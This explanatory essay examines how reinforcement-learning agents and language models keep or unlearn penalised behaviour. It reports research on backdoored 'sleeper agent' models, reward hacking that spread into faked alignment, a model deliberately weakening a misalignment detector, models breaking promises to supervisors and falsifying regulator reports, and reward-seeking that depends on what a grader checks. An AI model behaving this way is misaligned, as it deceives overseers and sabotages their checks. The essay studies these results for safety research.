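Later training can leave a habit in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic and Redwood Research reported a case in which nobody had trained the worst behaviour directly. The researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text, gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic used.

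The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the study, other bad behaviour appeared at the same point in training. The model began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with people who meant harm and fake good behaviour. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own project, it deliberately wrote a weak version of a tool for detecting its misalignment.

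The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in *agentic* tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with tools. More varied safety training was more effective.

This pattern resembles the behavior of a robot that has learned from new trips through one corridor but has not applied the lesson to another. The analogy is limited because a reward taught the model to cheat and no penalty had expired, and because the safety training added new lessons, whereas removing a penalty only stops an old one. Still, the pattern is a reason to test a corrected model in settings unlike those where developers corrected it. A model that had learned to refuse too much might become helpful in chat but still refuse when using tools, although the study did not test this.

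The designers could correct the robot's old experience by recalculating the stored rewards without the deduction. But when the researchers removed examples of cheating from the language model's training data, the model trained on the rest still became misaligned. The commentary suggests that the remaining examples contained enough other evidence of the same character. Closing the loopholes in the environments did work. When cheating succeeded only about half the time, the harm was roughly half as great.

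One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, leaves the cheating in place but changes how the prompt describes it. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but its other behaviour stays close to what it was before the cheating began. The same actions and rewards can therefore have different effects on a model, depending on what it takes the actions to mean.

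By analogy, a model might learn a narrower aversion if developers present a penalty as a temporary rule than if they present the answer as wrong in itself, but nobody tested that here. The method also has a limit. Oliver Habryka, a critic quoted in the commentary, points out that developers can tell a model that cheating is fine in a practice exercise, but they can't say so about a task where the result matters.

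Reframing would be more convenient if developers could do it once, before training, instead of in every prompt. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 invented documents describing cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They then trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

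The documents made the model speak more favourably about reward hacking, defend this view when challenged, and rate its own cheating more highly. Yet after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The misalignment score, an average of ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. Inoculation prompts kept the score close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

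In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents to link reward hacking with an unrelated trait, a tendency to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it relied more on consequences when judging actions. They conclude that the documents could create a new association but could not override the existing one between cheating and bad character, which the model had presumably learned in its original training. The documents may even have strengthened that association.

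The first experiment suggests that when developers withdraw a penalty, the model's answers about the change may not show whether its behavior has changed. A model could agree that a topic is now harmless, explain why, and still refuse to discuss it, so the developers would have to check what it does.

Once every attempt at a problem succeeds by cheating, all the attempts earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. In the runs with the documents, misalignment stayed flat from that point to the end of training. The policy-gradient robot became harder to correct with each further day on the wet floor, but a model trained with GRPO may largely stop changing once its behaviour is uniform, so more training under the same reward would neither strengthen the habit nor remove it.

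These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and Jose and Stastny note that a larger or better-designed set of documents might work. They also cite a replication in which the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. Models do not always keep what they learn first. Jose and Stastny cite research at OpenAI in which good behaviour taught through documents often disappeared during later training.

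### Whether a model follows a habit or its grader

Two models can avoid the same behavior for different reasons, and the difference matters once the penalty is removed. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could make a program pass its tests by writing in the expected results. It reasons that a grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly instead. Meinke calls this *reward-seeking* without reward hacking, because the model does what its designers intended but chooses it by working out what will earn reward. Another model might solve the problem properly without considering the reward. While the grader punishes cheating, the two models behave the same way. If the grader stops checking and the first model detects this, it no longer has that reason not to cheat.

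This is the practical side of the dispute over whether reward becomes an agent's goal. Højmark and colleagues found a way to measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They could not just put the information in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, the model decided to follow the user's preference because it expected graders to reward this.

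Instead, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second.

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. A model with a fixed habit writes the same way in both cases, so its gap is zero.

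The method has to set the grader's preferences against someone else's. When the researchers first taught models about one authority at a time, the models assumed that other authorities agreed with it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an invented European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and began using comprehensions. When the preferences conflicted, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please, at least on short Python tasks.

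The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. A late version broke the promise in 87 per cent of runs if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing the task, and in 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Believing that the grader rewards task completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68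 in the late version and about 2 in the early one.

The 87 per cent was close to the late version's rate before it had learned from any documents, so believing that the grader rewards task completion added little, while believing that it rewards honesty restrained the model. That restraint apparently depended on what the model believed the grader rewarded, and a model of this kind might abandon it if it learned that honesty was no longer rewarded. However, the experiment compared separate copies and did not change one copy's belief and then change it back.

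A second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also compares two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that training raised the gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap changed far less in a model based on Kimi K2.5, which fitted Redwood's view that this model had learned the cheating less deeply.

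The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model the public used. The trend varied between evaluations, and all the neutral tests involved programming. In some settings, the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. The researchers also cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one authority.

The results from *Shallow Beliefs* are also relevant here, because both studies use invented documents to change beliefs. They do not cast doubt on a large gap, which is itself a change in behaviour. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the model's behaviour may not depend on its grader, or the documents may not have changed the belief that guides its actions.

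In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore does not always measurably increase reward-seeking, and OpenAI's o3 may not be typical.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, addresses why some training might produce reward-seeking and other training might not. It introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.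 An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, is consistent with this prediction, since reward-seeking reasoning in the model can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

A simple calculation shows how training in more environments can favour a general strategy over local habits. Suppose each habit that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as common as a strategy of working out what the grader rewards, and a habit or strategy becomes 1 per cent more common with each training step in which it succeeds. With 1,000 steps in a single environment, both grow equally and the habit stays 100 times as common. If the developers spread the same steps evenly over ten environments, each local habit succeeds in 100 steps and grows 2.7-fold, while the general strategy succeeds in all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold. The general strategy ends up about 77 times as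 common as any one of the habits.

The calculation assumes that the general strategy succeeds as often as the habits do, which may not be true of a real model. The framework predicts which traits training favours, not how common they are in any particular model. The Olmo result could fit this prediction if that model's training was too narrow or too short, but this is a guess.

If the prediction is right, varied training changes the problem developers face when they withdraw a penalty. A model with many separate habits may need correction in each kind of task, as the cheating model did in chat and in agentic work. A model that follows its grader could drop the avoidance everywhere as soon as it learned that the penalty was gone. It might drop useful restraints just as quickly if it believed that nobody rewarded them any more.

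Even such a model could keep avoiding something harmless, because its belief about the grader can be out of date. Højmark and colleagues note that models sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present or what it rewards. If developers remove a penalty and nothing in the model's later training or instructions reflects the change, the model may keep avoiding the behavior it penalized.

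## Writing penalties that can be unlearned, and when they should not be

### When an old aversion deserves a new test

A test of the corridor gains the robot 3 on every remaining trip if the floor is dry and loses 17 once if it is still wet. Let h be the chance that the hazard is still there and N the number of trips the robot has left. If one visit settles the matter, the test is worth making when

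(1 − h) × 3N > h × 17.

Suppose the floor is probably still wet, with h = 0.9.

| Trips left | Cost of the test if the floor is wet | Expected gain | Expected loss | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 30 | 15.3 | yes |
| 20 | 17 | 6 | 15.3 | no |
| 100 | 10,000 | 30 | 9,000 | no |
| 20 | 10,000 | 6 | 9,000 | no |
| 20 | 3 | 6 | 2.7 | yes |

With a penalty of 17, the test is worthwhile if the robot has more than 51 trips left, even though it will probably fail. With a penalty of 10,000, the robot would need more than 30,000 trips, so the designers should want an aversion that never fades.

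In the last row, the designers reduce the points lost by testing, perhaps by sending the robot in slowly and without a parcel. They could also send a person with a moisture meter, which might use 5 points of staff time and carry almost no risk. That would be worth doing with only 20 trips left, even if a robot's fall would lose 10,000 points. High stakes are therefore a reason to look for a safer test before giving up on testing.

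The calculation changes if one trip may not reveal whether the floor is wet. Suppose the robot can detect the hazard only by falling, and it falls on one in ten trips when the floor is wet. A harmless trip then lowers h only from 0.9 to about 0.89, and it takes 21 harmless trips before the floor is more likely to be dry than wet.

People recovering from an injury face a similar choice. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, model somebody who does not know whether their back has healed. Strenuous activity is worth 100 if it has healed and −400 if it has not, while rest is worth −100 if it has healed and 100 if it has not, so activity is the better choice only if the chance of injury is below about 29 per cent. Before deciding, the person can probe the injury, for example by bending, which hurts only if the injury remains. They can also wait and see, but it takes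 about 36 observations made while waiting to be as informative as one probe.

In a model by Mahajan and colleagues, simulated patients who had healed tended to probe the injury and find out when the penalty for probing was 4. When it was 16, they waited instead, kept believing they were injured for longer, and chose rest more often. Mahajan and colleagues propose this as one way an injury can lead to chronic pain. They chose the penalties somewhat arbitrarily and have not yet fitted the model to patient data, so the model shows only that the mechanism is possible. It suggests that designers who want an aversion to be correctable should consider how much a test would reveal as well as how large its penalty would be.

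### Penalising the harm instead of the place

The designers penalize the robot for being in a corridor only because they want to prevent falls and believe that the corridor leads to them. The penalty makes avoiding the corridor a goal in itself, so the reward contains no separate belief about falls to revise when that belief becomes false.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues show how much damage designers can do by slightly confusing a means with an end. Suppose an agent waits in an ordinary state for 100 steps on average, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal worth 20 before starting again. It earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the designers give the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. Under this proxy, an agent earns 1 a step by staying in the intermediate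 state and about 0.21 by going on to the goal. The optimised agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible result. The paper proves that even a slight confusion can cause this failure if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

This mistake can arise even if nobody writes it into the reward. In a common method of reward learning, people choose between short stretches of behaviour, and a program infers a reward from their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in each stretch, but they may also consider what it is likely to lead to. If they do, a program given unlimited comparisons of single moves learns each state's long-run value and treats it as the reward. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it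 stopped on the top rung and stayed there.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which learns its reward from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. The learned reward might favour sessions in which a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, an early step in exposure therapy. A cured patient would stop coming and bring no further reward, so the therapist might keep asking for one minute and never build up to the longer periods the patient needs.

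The same method could produce an outdated penalty. A person who watches the robot enter a wet corridor may mark the trip as bad even if the robot does not slip. The program would then learn a penalty for the corridor that no designer had written, and this penalty would be outdated once the repair was made. The result about comparisons of single moves also applies here, because the program learns the long-run value of every state, and a place where people expect harm has a low value.

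If the designers penalise falls instead, the penalty cannot become outdated (case A), because the falls stop when the crew repairs the floor. However, the robot has to fall in order to learn. If a fall does 200 points' worth of damage and the step size is 0.2, one fall lowers the robot's estimate for the corridor from 8 to −32. The robot then needs 12 dry visits to recover, compared with 9 under the original penalty. Penalising the harm thus prevents outdated penalties but not persistent avoidance, which it may make harder to unlearn.

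### Conditions and expiry dates

Suppose the designers fit a moisture sensor and make the deduction only when the sensor reads wet. This can prevent persistent avoidance only if the robot also receives the reading. Otherwise, the fork looks the same on wet and dry days, and the robot has only one estimate for the corridor, which stays at −12 after the repair. If the reading is part of the robot's state, the robot can keep separate estimates for a wet corridor and a dry one. A robot that used the corridor before the leak still values the dry corridor at 8, so it returns as soon as the sensor reads dry.

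The drawback is that the robot now depends on the sensor. If the sensor reads dry on 5 per cent of wet trips, the robot drives through water on those trips and loses an average of 0.85 per wet trip. If the robot uses a neural network, some of its aversion to wet corridors may also spread to dry ones, because the network evaluates both with shared weights.

An expiry date requires no sensor and can be set with the test calculation. Suppose crews repair 5 per cent of the remaining leaks each week, so the chance that a given floor is still wet after w weeks is 0.95ʷ. If the robot will have 20 trips left when it runs the test, a test with a loss of 17 on a wet floor becomes worthwhile after five weeks. If the loss is 10,000, the wait is about 100 weeks.

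When the date arrives, somebody should inspect the floor. If the penalty were deleted automatically, a trained robot with its exploration turned off would keep taking the detour even if the floor were dry. A robot trained later would learn to use the corridor even if the floor were wet, because nothing in its reward would represent the danger.

### Why shaping cannot express a real harm

Designers often add rewards just to speed up learning, such as a bonus for moving towards the office. These bonuses can go wrong. Marklund and colleagues recall a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for getting closer to its goal and learned to circle it indefinitely.

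Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designers assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For a move from s to s′, they add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent gains no net reward from these additions by leaving a state and coming back. Any policy that is best with them is also best without them. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition may change which policy is best, unless the designers know more about the task.

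Suppose the designers try to write the corridor penalty in this form, with γ = 1, a potential of −20 for the corridor and 0 everywhere else. The robot loses 20 when it enters the corridor and gets 20 back when it leaves, so a delivery that way is still worth 8, and the corridor remains the best route even while the floor is wet. Potential-based shaping is safe because it is guaranteed not to change the best route, but a penalty for a real harm ought to change it, so shaping can't express that harm.

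Shaping can still express a hint, and an outdated hint leaves the best policy unchanged, but the robot may not find that policy. Suppose its estimates all start at 0, and after each move it replaces the estimate for that move with the newly calculated value. When it first enters the corridor, it receives −20 and lowers its estimate for turning into the corridor to −20. It gets the 20 back on the next move, but this raises only its estimate for continuing to the office. It would have to turn into the corridor again to correct the estimate for the turn, but the detour now has the higher estimate.

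*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, given the same experiences, an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose starting estimates include the potentials. A discouraging hint is therefore equivalent to a pessimistic starting estimate. Wiewiora notes that with pessimistic estimates, the time an agent takes to find a goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. With optimistic estimates, the time grows much more slowly, at least where each move always has the same result. Designers who use shaping should therefore prefer potentials that are too high to ones that are too low, provided the places they make attractive are safe to try.

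### Treating a penalty as evidence of what designers want

An agent might do better with an old penalty if it could consider why somebody wrote it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the true one instead of as its definition. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

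P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training).

Here β represents how well the designers write rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards could explain the written one.

The designers might have penalised the corridor because they want the robot to stay out of it whatever its condition, or because they want the robot to avoid wet floors. While the floor was wet, the detour served both aims, so the written reward is equally good evidence for each. If the robot assigned them equal probability beforehand, it should still do so when it first sees a dry floor. Taking the dry corridor is worth −12 if the designers object to the corridor itself and 8 if they object to water, for an average of −2. The robot should take the detour unless it assigns more than 85 per cent probability to water being the reason.

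The robot still behaves the same way, but it now has a reason to ask, which a robot that takes the penalty literally does not. With 20 trips left and even odds, an answer would save 3 points on each trip half the time, so it is worth 30 points on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass and a target. The designer's training map had no lava, so the designer never thought to penalise it. Lava covered about 5 per cent of each test map, and robots that took the reward literally could drive straight across it. The other robots inferred a range of possible true rewards and chose the route with the highest worst-case reward. They were much better at avoiding lava, but did less well when they relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

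The test involved a danger that the designer had forgotten, not one that had gone away, as with an outdated penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as "a giant pot of gold", and suggest asking the designer more questions. Their method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the possibilities it considers. For example, a robot with no concept of wetness could not infer that wetness was the reason for a penalty. A simple precaution is to record with each penalty what the designers were trying to prevent and the conditions at the time.

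### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Even if nobody remembers the reason for a penalty, people may still recognise that its results are bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that keeps the designers' reward and learns a correction to add to it. A person compares two runs, one by an agent trained on the current reward and one by a *reference policy*, such as an older controller. The program adjusts the correction to fit these judgments, retrains the agent and repeats the process.

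If the original reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the program tries to leave the reward unchanged. Otherwise, it favors lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too generous. An outdated penalty instead makes rewards too low.

The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic, insulin treatment, pandemic policy and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. It matched or beat every alternative in all four, including methods that learn a reward from scratch. A formula based on the true reward supplied the judgments, so the experiments did not test how well the method works with real people. In the tomato world, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the judgments. A judge who had been right about a pair 90 per cent of the time would then be right only 75 per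 cent of the time.

In one test, which resembled an outdated penalty, the researchers penalised the agent for visiting three of the nine tomato squares, although it should have visited all nine. The method eventually reached near-optimal performance, but it needed more comparisons than it did with an overgenerous reward. The insulin task has a similar fault, because its proxy penalises the cost of treatment that patients need, and the method did better than the alternatives there too.

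A reward that is too high is easier to correct than one that is too low, because the agent goes to the overrated place and the next comparison then includes it. An underrated place appears in a comparison only if the reference policy goes there. In one constructed example with n destinations, a single comparison corrected the overrated one, whereas comparing random pairs would have taken n/2 comparisons on average.

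Whether the robot can unlearn its avoidance of the corridor therefore depends on the reference policy. If the designers use the robot's old behaviour from the wet building, every comparison is between two detours, and the penalty survives. If they use a coin toss, half of the reference runs go through the corridor, and people can say they prefer those. The researchers found that a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, because the result depends on how widely the policy covers the possible states and actions. In a real building, though, the robot has to physically make the random policy's trips.

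Even with good coverage, the first correction might make the robot stop delivering. The program could put the corridor ahead by lowering the detour's reward below −12, and both routes would then be worth less than staying in the loading bay, which earns 0. Later comparisons should correct this, since the program gradually relaxes its preference for lowering rewards. Repair can also stop too early, because once the agent beats the reference policy, every comparison may confirm the current reward even though a better option exists. The paper includes a version of the method that explores further in such cases, but its main experiments do not use it because it is impractical in complex tasks.

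### Undoing an aversion that has already formed

Deleting an outdated penalty is quick, and it is enough if the robot has not been trained yet. A trained robot also needs new experience, or it has to be retrained from scratch, which takes time and discards whatever else it has learned.

With forced visits, a technician overrides the robot and sends it down the corridor until it prefers that route, which takes nine trips at a step size of 0.2. Someone must first check that the floor is dry, because once the designers have deleted the penalty, the corridor gives a reward of 8, wet or dry. Nine forced trips over a wet floor would therefore also teach the robot to prefer the corridor, with a 61 per cent chance of at least one fall during those trips.

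The designers could apply pressure indirectly by making the detour less rewarding, as Prasad did, but this risks creating a new aversion to the detour.

Simulated visits avoid the staff time and the danger. They are especially useful for a robot that averages all its past rewards, since it might need 567 dry trips, which a simulator can run quickly. But making the simulator accurate takes work. If its floor has too much grip, the robot may learn to drive faster than is safe in the real corridor.

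A value-learning robot could also update its estimate from other people's trips, provided the designers feed it a record of the state, the action and the reward. Nine deliveries by porters could therefore replace nine forced visits by the robot. The risk is that the porters' results may not apply to the robot, since a floor that is safe for someone in rubber boots may still be slippery for wheels.

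All these methods depend on somebody noticing that the aversion is outdated. An agent that explores may discover this itself, but ordinary exploration takes little account of how bad a mistake could be. An exploration bonus that grows with time would eventually send the robot back to a damp floor and, later, to a lift shaft.

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, propose a more cautious way to explore, based on how fear influences people's choices. Their agent learns the value of each action in the usual way. A separate *Pavlovian* system learns which states bring punishment and favours withdrawing from them, as an animal might flinch without considering what it would gain by staying. The agent combines the two:

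tendency to act = (1 − ω) × learned value + ω × fear.

The weight ω rises when results surprise the agent and falls when they become predictable, so the agent is most cautious when it knows least about its surroundings.

The researchers tested this in a grid world with a goal worth 1 and painful squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. With ω fixed at 0.5, the agent accumulated less pain than with ω at 0.1 or 0.9, but it took many more steps to reach the goal than a less fearful agent. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures because it stopped pursuing the goal and wandered. With a flexible ω, it was almost as safe as at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because one move in ten went astray at random, so the world never became fully predictable.

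Some evidence suggests that people do something similar. In a virtual-reality experiment, 28 volunteers chose whether to touch or withdraw from jellyfish that could give them a painful shock. A model with a flexible fear weight fitted their choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight. However, the predicted bias was not statistically significant in simple measures of their behaviour, so the evidence depends on the model comparison.

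This design would help while the robot was still learning about the building, but it would not end persistent avoidance. The detour is perfectly predictable, so the robot's fear would fade there whether the corridor was wet or dry. Its ordinary value estimate for the corridor would stay at −12, so it would still keep out. To decide when to return, the robot needs a measure of its uncertainty about the corridor itself, which low surprise elsewhere in the building cannot provide.

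### Giving reasons and keeping firm rules

A language model can take in an explanation, so its developers can give the reason for a rule along with the rule. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models, a document it uses in training. The constitution replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

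An explanation can help a language model in roughly the way the moisture reading helps the robot in the corridor. A model that has learned only "stay out of the corridor" cannot tell from the rule whether it still applies when the floor is dry. If the model has also learned the reason, that you may slip on the wet floor and hurt somebody, it can work out when the rule lapses. It can also apply that reason where nobody wrote a rule, such as on an icy ramp.

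This works only if the reason guides what the model does as well as what it says. Jose and Stastny's experiment with training documents showed that a reason can guide one without the other.

A model that can set a rule aside when the reason for the rule no longer holds can also do so by mistake. Suppose somebody tells the robot that the floor is dry, and 5 per cent of such reports are false. If the robot believes the report for a single trip, it gains an average of 2.85 from the chance that the report is true and loses an average of 0.85 from the chance that it is false, so it should believe it. If the robot instead loses 10,000 on a wet trip, the average loss is 500, and believing the report makes sense only if fewer than about one report in 3,300 is false.

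Few judgments are that reliable, and a person who wants the model to do something harmful has a strong reason to tell it a convincing story. This is an argument for firm rules when the stakes are high. A model that follows a firm rule doesn't have to decide whether the story is true, and its developers can test the rule more easily because the right answer doesn't depend on the story's details. The drawback is that the model will refuse in some cases where the danger has passed. For a harm of this size, a lasting aversion is an advantage, as with the stored catastrophes in intrinsic fear.

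A rule can be firm for the model and still be open to revision by the people responsible for it. They can check whether the danger still exists, compare evidence and take their time, whereas the model may have to decide during a single conversation with someone it cannot identify. If they find that the danger has gone, they can change the rule and retrain the model. This keeps the decision to retest away from the model, whose mistake would do the most harm, but it works only if somebody carries out the reviews.

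Anthropic's constitution includes a related priority concerning human oversight. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That could one day cease to be true, but a model with flawed values might misjudge whether it had, which counts against letting the model decide for itself.
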